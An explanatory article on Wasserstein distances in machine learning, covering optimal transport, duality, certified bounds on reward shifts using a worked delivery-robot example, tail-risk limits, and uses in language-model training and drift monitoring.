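# Wasserstein distance for comparing output and reward distributions in machine learning, and the case for certified bounds

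## What a Wasserstein distance measures

A Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each distribution is a pile of earth with a total mass of one, the distance is the least average effort needed to move the first pile into the shape of the second, where a shovelful takes more effort the further it travels. Mathematicians call this problem optimal transport, and computer scientists often call the simplest version of the distance the earth mover's distance. In machine learning, people use it to compare generated images with real ones, the rewards of one agent with those of another, or this year's data with last year's.

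### Outputs, rewards and incoming data

An image generator takes a vector of random noise and returns a picture. The distribution of these pictures over random draws of the noise is the generator's output distribution. If X has a given distribution, the distribution of f(X) is called the pushforward of that distribution under f. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) gives a small example in which x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then squared. The square is at most 1/4 exactly when x is at most 1/2, so the pushforward has half its mass on the first quarter of the interval. A neural network transforms the distribution of its inputs in the same way, but with a much more complicated f.

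Researchers often score such a generator with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They run real and generated pictures through a fixed feature extractor, find the mean and covariance of each set of features, and compute a squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. This is a stand-in for the distance between the actual feature distributions.

For rewards, suppose a delivery robot earns 0.8 for every completed trip. Under its old controller every trip pays 0.8. Under a new one, one trip in a hundred ends in a collision and pays −10. How often each payoff turns up is the reward distribution, and it has changed even though 99 trips out of 100 look exactly as before. (Most agents collect many rewards in an episode. Their total, usually discounted, is the return, and it has a distribution of its own.)

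A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data the model later receives. For example, a classifier trained on uncompressed photographs might later run on JPEG files. A person would see the same objects in both, but the network receives different numbers. Wu notes that resizing and JPEG compression alone can change an FID score.

### From a pile of sand to a formula

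In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) restate his question in modern terms in *Statistical Optimal Transport*. The pile and the ditch must have the same volume, so we can set that volume to one and treat each as a probability distribution. A transport map T sends the sand at x to T(x). The pushforward of the pile's distribution under T must equal the ditch's distribution, and the aim is to minimize the average distance the sand travels.

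A transport map does not always exist. If all the sand is at 0 and half of it must go to −1 and half to 1, no map works, because a function sends 0 to only one place. There was no satisfactory way around this until 1942, when the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed the mass to split. His transport plan is like a table with a row for every source, a column for every destination, and in each cell the amount of mass that moves between them. Each row must add up to the mass at its source, and each column to the mass needed at its destination. Such a plan is called a coupling, which is a joint distribution whose marginals are the two given distributions. At least one coupling always exists, because you can spread the sand from every source over all destinations in proportion to what they need, which makes the two variables independent.

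What remains is the price of a move. Choose a ground metric d(x, y), meaning a distance between individual points, and a power p of at least 1. Writing Π(μ, ν) for the set of all couplings of two distributions μ and ν, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\left(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\int d(x,y)^p\,d\pi(x,y)\right)^{1/p}.$$

The integral is the average of the distance raised to the power p under the plan π. The infimum is the smallest such average over all plans, and the p-th root returns it to the units of d. Both distributions need a finite p-th moment, or the result could be infinite. Under that condition Wp is a metric: it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, it is symmetric, and the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

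The Wasserstein distance depends heavily on the ground metric. For rewards this is normally |x − y|, so the Wasserstein distance is in units of reward, and multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies the distance by 100. For images the choice is much less obvious. Pixel-by-pixel distance and distance between learned features can give very different results for which two pictures are close, and any flaws in the ground metric carry over to the Wasserstein distance.

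The distance is named after Leonid Vaserstein mostly by accident. According to Vershik's *Kantorovich metric*, Kantorovich's 1942 note already contained the general problem and a test for whether a plan is optimal, and Kantorovich connected it with Monge's sand only in a later note. Vaserstein came to the distance afterwards and considered only p = 1. Roland Dobrushin, who headed the laboratory where Vaserstein worked, proposed the name, which *Convex optimization* (2021) dates to 1970. *Stochastic control liaisons* (2020) explains that Dobrushin knew Vaserstein's paper but not Kantorovich's. Vershik and some others still write "Kantorovich metric".

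### On a line, the distance is an area

Rewards, losses and error rates are single numbers, and for single numbers there is no need to search through couplings. Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a value at or below x. Then

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left|F_\mu(x)-F_\nu(x)\right|dx,$$

which is the area between the two curves.

On a line, the 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the area between their cumulative distribution functions (CDFs). Suppose the first distribution has 30% of its mass to the left of a point x and the second has 50%. Any plan for moving the first onto the second must then carry at least 20% of the mass leftward across x, which is the gap between the two CDFs at x. Adding up the mass that crosses each x gives the total distance travelled, weighted by mass, so no plan can have a total smaller than the area.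 De Angelis and Gray (2021) turn this argument into a proof in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*. They also identify the plan that reaches the minimum at every x, which keeps the mass in order by moving the lowest 1% to the lowest 1%, the median to the median, and so on.

The same orderly plan is optimal for every p, and this leads to the quantile formula. Write F⁻¹(t) for the quantile function, the value below which a fraction t of the mass lies. Then

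$$W_p(\mu,\nu)^p=\int_0^1\left|F_\mu^{-1}(t)-F_\nu^{-1}(t)\right|^p dt.$$

Wu traces the Wasserstein distance to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet. For two equal-sized samples of real numbers, the p-Wasserstein distance can be computed in one line of code by sorting both lists, pairing their values in order, averaging the p-th powers of the absolute differences, and taking the p-th root.

None of this holds in higher dimensions. Images and embeddings have no single order from lowest to highest, so no plan can simply match them in order, and the exact distance soon becomes hard to compute.

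### The same number from test functions

W1 has another formula with no transport plan in it. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its value changes by no more than the distance between its inputs, that is, if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual is

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\left(\int f\,d\mu-\int f\,d\nu\right).$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance between μ and ν is the largest gap between a function's average under μ and its average under ν, among all functions whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points.

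It is not obvious that this should equal the cost of moving earth. It helps to think of f as the height of a landscape with no slope steeper than 45 degrees. Start with the pile μ lying on that landscape and move it, by any plan you like, into the position ν. The average height lost is ∫f dμ − ∫f dν, and it does not depend on the plan, because only the starting and finishing positions matter. On a landscape this gentle, a shovelful that travels a distance of 3 loses at most 3 in height. So every plan travels at least as far as it descends, for every permitted landscape:

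$$\int f\,d\mu-\int f\,d\nu\;\le\;W_1(\mu,\nu)\;\le\;\int d(x,y)\,d\pi(x,y).$$

The two sides can also be equal. A plan is optimal exactly when some 1-Lipschitz function drops by the full distance along every route the plan uses, which is the largest drop the Lipschitz condition allows. Vershik credits this criterion to Kantorovich and Rubinshtein. If no such function existed, some group of trips could swap destinations and reduce the total distance, so the plan would not be optimal.

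The double inequality will matter more than the equality. Any coupling gives an upper bound on W1, and any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound. Couplings also give upper bounds on Wp for every p. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) proves this as a lemma in two lines, because the infimum over all couplings cannot exceed the transport cost of any one of them.

### One example in full

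Go back to the delivery robot and consider three reward distributions.

- P always pays 0.8.
- Q pays 0.8 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01.
- R always pays 0.692.

Start with P and Q. All of P's mass sits at 0.8, and 99% of it is already where Q needs it. The remaining 1% has to travel from 0.8 to −10, a distance of 10.8. There is only one coupling here, since all the mass starts from a single point, and

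$$W_1(P,Q)=0.99\times 0+0.01\times 10.8=0.108.$$

Between P and R, all of the mass moves and none of it goes far:

$$W_1(P,R)=1\times(0.8-0.692)=0.108.$$

The area between the cumulative distribution functions gives the same distance. Between −10 and 0.8, Q's function is 0.01 and P's is 0, so the region between them is 10.8 wide and 0.01 high, with an area of 0.108. For P and R, the region is 0.108 wide and 1 high, which gives the same area. The dual also gives 0.108 with the test function f(x) = x, which is 1-Lipschitz. The mean of P is 0.8, and the mean of Q is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.692, the same as R's, so the difference in means is 0.108 for both pairs. This lower bound from the dual equals the upper bound from the transport plan, so both distances are exactly 0.108.

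W1 equals the difference in means both times because one variable is at least as high as the other at every quantile. All the mass then moves in one direction, so the average distance moved equals the change in the average. De Angelis and Gray prove this for a variable that is strictly higher at every quantile, but the argument also works with ties, and P ties with Q on 99% of the levels.

So W1 rates a robot that crashes once in a hundred trips and a robot that earns slightly less every time as equally far from the original. To W2 they are nothing alike:

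$$W_2(P,Q)=\sqrt{0.01\times 10.8^2}=1.08,\qquad W_2(P,R)=\sqrt{0.108^2}=0.108.$$

Squaring the distances before averaging gives one long move more weight than many short ones. When a fraction t of the mass moves a distance of 1 and the rest stays put, Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives Wp as t to the power 1/p. With t = 0.01 and a move of 10.8 instead of 1, the distance from P to Q is 0.108 at p = 1, 1.08 at p = 2 and about 3.4 at p = 4. As p grows, it approaches 10.8, the longest move in the plan, which is W∞. The distance from P to R is 0.108 at every p.

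Two other measures are common in machine learning. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(μ‖ν), is the average under μ of the logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to ν's.

| | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| W2 | 1.08 | 0.108 |
| W∞ | 10.8 | 0.108 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 |
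| KL from P to the other, KL(P‖·) | 0.01005 | infinite |
| KL from the other to P, KL(·‖P) | infinite | infinite |

Q is almost the same as P by total variation, and R is as far from P as possible. Someone who cares about crashes would want the opposite ranking. Total variation depends on how much mass is in the wrong place, not on how far it is from the right place. R would still be at total variation 1 from P if its reward were 0.7999999. In each pair, all the mass that moves goes the same distance, so W1 is total variation times that distance (0.01 × 10.8 for Q and 1 × 0.108 for R). Peyré shows that, on any finite set of points, W1 lies between total variation times the smallest distance between two points and total variation times the largest.

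Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever its first argument puts mass on something that is impossible under its second, though some writers, including Wu, leave it undefined in that case. The crash reward of −10 is possible under Q but impossible under P, so KL(Q‖P) is infinite. It would still be infinite if the crash had a probability of one in a billion. Every reward possible under P is also possible under Q, and KL(P‖Q) is log(1/0.99), about 0.01. P and R have no value in common, so the divergence between them is infinite in both directions.

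A finite sample consists of isolated points, and a continuous distribution gives each point probability zero. The KL divergence from the sample to the continuous distribution it came from is therefore infinite, and the total variation is 1, however large the sample. The Wasserstein distance stays finite and informative, and Chewi and colleagues give this as a reason why statisticians use it to track how fast samples approach the true distribution.

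### Wasserstein balls

Often the second distribution is unknown but should be close to the first. A Wasserstein ball is the set of all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance, the radius, of a reference distribution. In the usual application, which Peyré describes, a developer draws a ball around a training sample and looks for a model that does well on the worst distribution in the ball. The radius is in the units of the ground metric, so it can represent how much noise in the features or drift in the data the developer will tolerate. Reinforcement learning researchers put similar balls around an agent's rewards.

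The guarantee a Wasserstein bound gives depends on the order p as much as on the radius. The W1 ball of radius 0.108 around P contains both Q and R, which lie on its edge. The W2 ball of the same radius still contains R but not Q, whose W2 distance from P is ten times the radius. For its reward distribution to fit inside the W2 ball, a robot that otherwise receives a reward of 0.8 could crash on no more than one trip in ten thousand, since 10.8 × √0.0001 = 0.108.

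### Estimates and bounds

The numbers so far are exact because P, Q and R were fully specified. In practice, people work from a simulator, a network or logs, and report a number in place of the true distance. The justification for these numbers varies widely.

Suppose a tester knows that the old controller always earns a reward of 0.8, and watches the new one for 100 independent trips. The natural estimate, called a plug-in estimate, is the distance between P and the observed rewards. With k crashes in the sample, it equals 10.8 × k/100. If the new controller follows Q, there is a 37% chance of seeing no crashes, which makes the estimate zero. There is another 37% chance of seeing one crash, which makes the estimate equal to the true distance, 0.108. In the remaining 26% of cases, there are two or more crashes and the estimate is at least twice the true distance. The tester can't tell from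 the estimate alone which of these cases has occurred.

FID is also an estimate, and it is biased. Wu reports that its expected value on a finite sample can differ from its value on the full distribution by an amount that can depend on the model being tested, so a comparison at a fixed sample size can rank two generators in the wrong order.

A high-confidence bound also uses random samples, but it comes with a proof. Suppose the tester knows that every trip's reward lies between −10 and 0.8, and sees 100 clean trips. If the true rate of bad trips were q, the probability of 100 clean trips would be (1 − q)^100, which falls below 5% once q exceeds 0.0295. Each bad trip contributes at most 10.8, so the tester can report that W1 is at most 0.319, using a method that fails with probability at most δ = 0.05. This bound is three times the true value, but it is far better than reporting zero. The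 5% covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and the proof still depends on its assumptions. Without the floor of −10, the guarantee no longer holds, because a disaster with a reward of −10,000 that happens once in a thousand trips adds about 10 to the distance, and 100 trips will miss it nine times out of ten.

Suppose instead that an engineer can prove from the controller's design that it crashes on at most 2% of trips, with the same limits on pay. Pairing the old and new controllers trip by trip gives a coupling. The average difference in pay under this coupling is at most 0.02 × 10.8, so W1 is at most 0.216. The argument uses no sample, so there is no δ, and the bound is certain if the assumptions are true.

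Matthias Gelbrich showed in 1990, as Wu sets out, that the squared W2 between any two distributions is at least the value that the Gaussian formula behind FID gives for their means and covariances. For numbers on a line, the formula is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For P and Q it gives 0.0117 + 1.1547 = 1.1664, which is 1.08 squared, so in this case the lower bound equals the exact value. The bound always holds when the means and covariances are the true ones, but everyone who computes an FID takes them from a finite sample of pictures, so the result is an estimate.

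A proven bound can also be loose. The distance from Q to itself is zero, but the coupling that treats the two copies of Q as independent gives an average distance of 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 10.8, or about 0.214. "W1 is at most 0.214" is therefore a correct certified bound, even though 0.214 is twice the distance between P and Q.

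## What a small distance guarantees, and what it leaves out

A company that runs delivery robots cares about average pay, repair bills and the worst trips. A bound on the Wasserstein distance helps the company only if it limits how much those can change. It does limit how much averages can change.

### From a distance to an average

By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual, the averages of a 1-Lipschitz function under P and Q differ by at most W1. If f is L-Lipschitz, then f/L is 1-Lipschitz, and multiplying by L gives the Lipschitz transfer inequality:

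$$\left|E_P f-E_Q f\right|\le L\cdot W_1(P,Q).$$

As Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) point out in *Wasserstein GAN*, the largest gap between the expected values of f under two distributions, over all L-Lipschitz functions f, is exactly L times their W1 distance. No constant smaller than L therefore works for every such f.

Suppose the company's repair fund pays out 2 for every unit by which a trip's reward falls short of 0.8. The payout is 2-Lipschitz in the reward, so any robot within 0.108 of P costs the fund at most 0.216 per trip on average. Q costs 0.01 × 21.6 = 0.216 per trip, and R costs 2 × 0.108 = 0.216.

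Pass marks are a different matter. If the company counts trips that earn less than 0.75, P has none and every trip under R is one, although R is only 0.108 away. A pass mark is a jump, and a function with a jump has no finite L. You can get something back by allowing a margin s. If X has distribution P, Y has distribution Q and the cheapest plan pairs them, then

$$\Pr_Q(Y\le t)\;\le\;\Pr_P(X\le t+s)+\frac{W_1(P,Q)}{s}.$$

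If Y is at or below t, either X is at or below t + s or the two are more than s apart. The share of mass that moves further than s can't exceed W1/s, because otherwise the average distance moved would be greater than W1. Every trip under P has a reward of at least 0.8, so for t = −5 we can use any s below 5.8. At most 0.108/5.8, or 1.9%, of trips can therefore have a reward of −5 or less under any distribution within 0.108 of P. Under Q the share is 1%. For the pass mark of 0.75, s has to stay below 0.05, which makes the bound greater than 2 and therefore useless, since a probability can't exceed 1.

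*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) gives a result of this kind for a detector of machine-written text. It assumes that the W1 distance between calibration texts and deployment texts, measured on the detector's internal representations, is below some constant. Both error rates can then worsen by an amount that grows with the constant, with a trade-off between that amount and the probability mass near the threshold. A detector that gives many texts borderline scores therefore gets a poor guarantee even for a small shift.

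### Safety needs an upper bound, and a shift needs a lower one

Guaranteeing that an average will not move much requires an upper bound on W1. The engineer who proved from the controller's design that W1 is at most 0.216 can guarantee average pay of at least 0.8 − 0.216 = 0.584. The tester who saw 100 clean trips and reported an upper bound of 0.319 can guarantee at least 0.481, using a method that fails at most 5% of the time. A plug-in estimate of zero gives no such guarantee, because it is not an upper bound on W1.

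The engineer's upper bound of 0.216 is not evidence of a change, because a distance of zero also satisfies it. Showing a shift requires a positive lower bound, which a single test function can provide. If the company can prove that average reward fell by at least 0.05, then W1 is at least 0.05 and the two distributions differ. A lower bound on W1 doesn't by itself show whether the change is for the worse. A robot that always receives a reward of 0.9 is 0.1 away from P, but that change would be acceptable. Failing to find a suitable test function doesn't show that there is no shift, because the search may have missed one.

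### When the distributions do not overlap

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example of how other measures fail when two distributions share no points. One distribution is spread evenly along a vertical line segment in the plane, and the other along an identical segment a distance θ to the right. W1 is |θ|. For every θ other than zero, total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite in both directions, as for P and R, and Jensen–Shannon divergence (the average KL divergence from each distribution to their even mixture) is log 2. An algorithm that tries to slide one segment onto the other can't use these three measures to find which way to move, but it can use the slope of W1, which exists at every θ except zero.

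Arjovsky and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if a generator's outputs vary continuously with its parameters, so does the W1 distance from its output distribution to the data distribution. The KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences don't always have this property, so they argue for training image generators on an approximation of W1.

W1 has this smoothness, but a small W1 guarantees less than a small total variation or KL divergence does. On a bounded space, W1 goes to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly, which means that the average of every bounded continuous function converges. Total variation going to zero implies weak convergence, and KL going to zero implies both, but the converses are false. In the example above, W1 goes to zero as θ does, while total variation stays at 1.

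On an unbounded space, convergence in W1 is stronger than weak convergence. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives an example from the mathematician Richard Dudley, the distributions with mass 1 − 1/n at 0 and mass 1/n at n. As n grows, these distributions converge weakly to a point mass at 0, but their mean and their W1 distance from the point mass are always 1.

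More generally, Wp controls the p-th moment. The only way to move a distribution to a single point at 0 is to send everything there, so the Wp distance to that point is the p-th root of the average of |X|^p. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\left|\,(E|X|^p)^{1/p}-(E|Y|^p)^{1/p}\,\right|\le W_p(P,Q).$$

A small Wp distance does not guarantee that moments of order higher than p are close. For example, suppose a distribution has one part in 10,000 of its mass at 100 and the rest at 0. Its W1 distance from a point mass at 0 is only 0.01, but its mean square is 1, while the point mass has a mean square of 0.

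### The worst one per cent

People who worry about accidents usually look at the tail. Write A_α for the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In finance this is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), usually with losses in place of rewards. In terms of the quantile function,

$$A_\alpha(P)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_P^{-1}(t)\,dt.$$

Subtract the same expression for Q and take absolute values inside the integral. Integrating the gap between the quantile functions from 0 to α can't give more than integrating it from 0 to 1, which gives W1. So

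$$\left|A_\alpha(P)-A_\alpha(Q)\right|\le\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\left|F_P^{-1}(t)-F_Q^{-1}(t)\right|dt\le\frac{W_1(P,Q)}{\alpha}.$$

Prashanth and Bhat (2019) prove the same inequality from the dual in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*. They use the fact that the amount by which a loss exceeds a fixed level is a 1-Lipschitz function of the loss. (Their α is the share of outcomes outside the tail, so their bound has 1 − α underneath.)

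In the robot example with α = 0.01, the worst 1% of trips under P have an average reward of 0.8. Under Q, the worst 1% are the crashes, with a reward of −10. The tail average changes by 10.8, which equals the bound of 0.108/0.01, so the inequality is tight. A distance that looks negligible next to a typical reward of 0.8 can therefore allow a disastrous change in the worst trips. Under R, the worst 1% have an average reward of 0.692, a change of 0.108, but the bound is still 10.8 because Q and R are the same W1 distance from P.

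This is the most serious objection to W1 as a safety measure. One reply is to raise p. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the tail average changes by at most Wp/α^(1/p). The proof adds one step to the one above, using the fact that an average of absolute gaps never exceeds the p-th root of the average of their p-th powers.

| Order p | Bound on the change in the worst 1%, P to Q | Bound on the change in the worst 1%, P to R |
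|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.34 |
| ∞ | 10.8 | 0.108 |
| Actual change | 10.8 | 0.108 |

The bound for Q can't be lowered, because Q reaches it. For R, the bound falls towards the true value as p grows. Proving that W1 is at most 0.01 or that W2 is at most 0.1 is enough to keep the worst 1% from changing by more than 1. Neither target is easier to meet in general. When everything moves the same distance, W1 and W2 are equal, so the W2 target is ten times looser. For Q, W2 is ten times W1, so the two targets are equally hard.

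A limit on how extreme outcomes can be also helps, though less than one might hope. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a worst case shaped like Q, with all the mass at 0 except a fraction ε placed as far out as a limit on the p-th moment allows. The change in the tail average is then proportional to ε to the power 1 − 1/p. With a limit on the second moment, moving 100 times less mass reduces the change only by a factor of 10.

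### Choosing the distance between points

A Wasserstein distance depends on the units of the ground metric, so a value like 0.3 means very little on its own. The choice of units doesn't affect the bound in the transfer inequality, because rescaling the metric multiplies W1 and divides the Lipschitz constant L of f by the same factor, leaving the product L·W1 unchanged.

With several features the problem doesn't cancel. If the ground metric adds a difference in speed to a difference in battery charge, someone has to decide how many metres per second are worth one percentage point of charge. The ground metric determines which functions the guarantee covers, so it is sensible to start from the function you want to protect and pick a metric for which you know that function's Lipschitz constant. An extreme choice sets the distance between any two different points to 1. Every function with values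 between 0 and 1 is then 1-Lipschitz, even if it has jumps, and W1 becomes total variation, as *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes.

Researchers use W1 to compare language models with people partly because survey answers have a natural ground metric. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", neighboring options are 1 apart, and dividing the distance by the number of options minus one puts it between 0 and 1. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses this normalized distance to compare three open-weight models with World Values Survey data for 63 types of respondent in three countries. The worst match in any country was between Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, and Chinese respondents. The distance of 0.436 means that the model's answers would have to move, on average, 44%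 of the way across the scale to match theirs. Fine-tuning another model, Bielik-11B, on the five respondent types it matched worst reduced its misalignment by 16.8%, but its worst matches shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese respondents.

W1 still assumes equal steps between options, and this assumption affects the results. Suppose people split 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent over five options, and a model always picks the fourth. Total variation is 0.8 and the normalized W1 is 0.3. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found the same effect in real models. The models' token probabilities concentrate on one option, usually next to the most popular human answer, and W1 penalizes this much less than total variation does. That is a flaw if the goal is to test whether a model reproduces the *spread* of human opinion. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which compares simulated and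 human business decisions such as prices and order quantities, addresses this by splitting the gap into a difference in means and a difference in dispersion.

Free text has no such scale, so people measure distance between embeddings, the vectors a neural network assigns to words or passages. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. When developers train a language model on human preferences, they usually add a KL penalty that keeps it close to the model they started from. Suppose the original model always answers "cat" when shown a picture of a cat, while one retrained model always answers "kitten" and another always answers "table". KL is infinite for both retrained models, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both. A Wasserstein penalty based on distances between words is smaller for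 "kitten" than for "table". In the paper's experiments, models trained with an approximate Wasserstein penalty beat models trained with KL and related penalties.

The example works because everyone agrees about cats and tables. If an embedding put "safe" next to "unsafe", a model could reverse the meaning of its output and the Wasserstein distance, correctly computed, would still be small.

There is also direct evidence that embedding distance can fail to predict what people want it to. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested whether detectors of machine-written text do worse on language models whose outputs lie further away in embedding space. It measured the drop in AUROC, a score for how well a detector ranks machine text above human text. The rank correlations between W2 and this drop were expected to be positive, but they were −0.369 and −0.322 (p = 0.070 and 0.117). These results are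 too weak to show that distance helps detectors, but they don't support the idea that it hurts them.

This does not contradict the transfer inequality, which gives only an upper bound on the damage, and only for functions with a known Lipschitz constant in that embedding. Nobody had such a constant for these detectors. Without one, an embedding distance may correlate with the damage but does not bound it, and in this case the two were not correlated.

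### Other ways to compare distributions

Each of the usual alternatives protects a different set of functions.

| Distance | What a small value guarantees | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Averages of Lipschitz functions barely change | Exact thresholds and rare disasters can escape |
| Total variation (TV) | Every event keeps nearly the same probability | Equals 1 without overlap, and ignores how far mass moves |
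| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Every event keeps nearly the same probability, since 2·TV² ≤ KL | Can be infinite, and needs probabilities as well as samples |
| Hellinger (H) | Every event keeps nearly the same probability, since TV ≤ H | Equals √2 without overlap, and also needs probabilities |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Averages of functions that are smooth in the sense of a chosen kernel barely change | Depends on the kernel, and can ignore how far away an outlier is |
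| Cramér | For single numbers, averages of functions with a limited total squared slope barely change | Gives rare events even less weight than W1 |

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. For countable outcomes its square is 2(1 − Σ√(pq)), where p and q are the two probabilities of each outcome. The distance is 0.10 between P and Q and √2 between P and R. Gibbs and Su attribute its appeal to how well it handles independent components, since one minus half the squared distance is the product of the same quantity for each component. KL is similarly convenient because it adds up over independent components, and developers can compute it for language models directly from the token probabilities.

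None of the three is much good for finding the crashing robot, and neither are the measures in the last two rows. MMD is the largest gap in averages over a class of functions defined by a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two points are. It is easy to estimate from samples because it needs no search for the best plan or test function. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the MMD is 0.014 between P and Q and 0.108 between P and R. The kernel treats all points more than a few widths apart as equally dissimilar, so a crash with a reward of −1,000 would give the same 0.014.

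The Cramér distance is the integral of the *squared* gap between two cumulative distribution functions. It is 10.8 × 0.01² = 0.00108 between P and Q, and 0.108 × 1² = 0.108 between P and R. The crashing robot (Q) is therefore a hundred times closer to the original than the robot with slightly lower reward (R) under the Cramér distance, while the two are equally far from the original under W1.

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) nevertheless call the Cramér distance "strictly superior" for machine learning in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, because minimizing the Wasserstein distance to samples can train a model toward the wrong distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and a model predicts heads with probability θ. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the model's W1 distance to a single toss is 1 − θ after heads and θ after tails, so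 on average it is 0.3(1 − θ) + 0.7θ = 0.3 + 0.4θ. This is smallest at θ = 0, so a model trained to minimize it would predict that the coin never lands heads. The Cramér distance squares both terms, and the average 0.3(1 − θ)² + 0.7θ² is smallest at the correct value, θ = 0.3.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that larger samples don't remove the problem in general, because for any sample size some coin gives a substantial bias. In an experiment on predicting the year of a song, a network trained on the sample Wasserstein loss did significantly worse than one trained on the Cramér distance, even when they scored both by Wasserstein loss. These results are a good reason not to train on small-sample Wasserstein distances, but they don't count against a certified bound on W1, which doesn't depend on an unbiased gradient. Their description of the Cramér distance as "strictly superior" should not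 persuade anyone concerned about rare crashes.

The choice of distance also matters when it constrains how far a model may change. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) considers a generator whose outputs cluster around −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and a reward that is highest at 2. A KL penalty mostly shifts weight from the left cluster to the right one. A squared W2 penalty, at the strength the paper illustrates, sends every output y to 1 + y/2, which moves the left cluster to around 0, between the two original clusters. About a third of the new outputs fall within 0.35 of zero, where the original generator put less than 1%. If the outputs were images, the new model would count as close to the original in W2 while producing many images unlike anything the original usually made. KL penalizes this change heavily. However,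 the paper also shows that for some simple rewards the Wasserstein version is easy to compute and the KL version is intractable.

### Hidden states and drift monitors

Several groups now apply W1 inside language-model training. *SAHOO* (2026), a set of safeguards for models that improve themselves over repeated cycles, keeps a buffer of recent response embeddings and uses their W1 distance from a baseline as one of its drift signals. A jump in that signal is a reason to look at the responses, but a flat signal does not give a certified bound on harm, because it is estimated from a buffer and comes without a Lipschitz constant connecting the embeddings to harm.

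*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses W1 to find where a chain of reasoning goes wrong. In GRPO, a common training method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and every token in a solution gets the same credit or blame. The paper's method cuts the solutions into overlapping spans and treats the hidden states in each span (one internal vector per token) as a distribution. For each span of a wrong solution, it finds the nearest span in any correct one, and vice versa. Tokens in spans that are far from their nearest match get more of the credit or blame.

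To check the idea, they stopped solutions partway through, had the model finish each one 16 times, and recorded how often it got the right answer. Success rate and W1, averaged by position in the text, had a rank correlation of −0.96. Two quantities that both drift steadily along a text will correlate strongly, so the correlation between local changes in the two, which was −0.42, is more informative. In training, the method raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by about 1.5 points over GRPO for each of three models. The gains on code were smaller.

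The paper also proves that spans after an error lie further away than spans before it, provided the true gap is more than twice a noise term. That term shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of tokens in a span and d is the dimension of the hidden states. With 100 tokens and thousands of dimensions, this factor is above 0.99, so the noise term barely shrinks and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

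One of those experiments replaced W1 with other distances. MMD did almost as well, and so did Chamfer distance, which matches each point to its nearest neighbour in the other set. The cosine distance between the average hidden states peaked at 48.4%, below the 48.8% of plain GRPO. Comparing whole distributions instead of their averages clearly mattered here, but using W1 instead of the alternatives that need less computation made little difference.

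## Theorems on why the exact distance is out of reach

The transfer inequality limits how far an average can move, but applying it requires knowing W1 or a bound on it. For images, embeddings and text, people rarely know the exact value, for two unrelated reasons. Computing it can take impractically long even when both distributions are fully specified. Usually they aren't, so people work from samples, which in high dimensions resemble the underlying distribution much less than one would expect.

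### Two finite distributions

Suppose μ puts mass a_i on each of n points x_i, and ν puts mass b_j on each of n points y_j. Kantorovich's table of moves then has n² cells, and finding the cheapest table is a linear program:

$$W_p(\mu,\nu)^p=\min_{\pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d(x_i,y_j)^p\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\pi_{ij}=a_i,\;\;\sum_i\pi_{ij}=b_j.$$

With 10,000 pictures on each side there are 100 million unknowns and 20,000 constraints.

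Every linear program has a dual. Here it is

$$\max_{u,v}\;\sum_i a_iu_i+\sum_j b_jv_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i+v_j\le d(x_i,y_j)^p.$$

Suppose a haulage firm charges u_i per unit to collect at x_i and v_j per unit to deliver at y_j. If the two charges never add up to more than the cost of making the trip yourself, the firm's total bill can't exceed the cost of any transport plan. The highest such bill equals the cost of the cheapest plan. A solver that returns both a plan and a set of such charges therefore proves how accurate its answer is, even if you stop it early, because the true value lies between the two totals.

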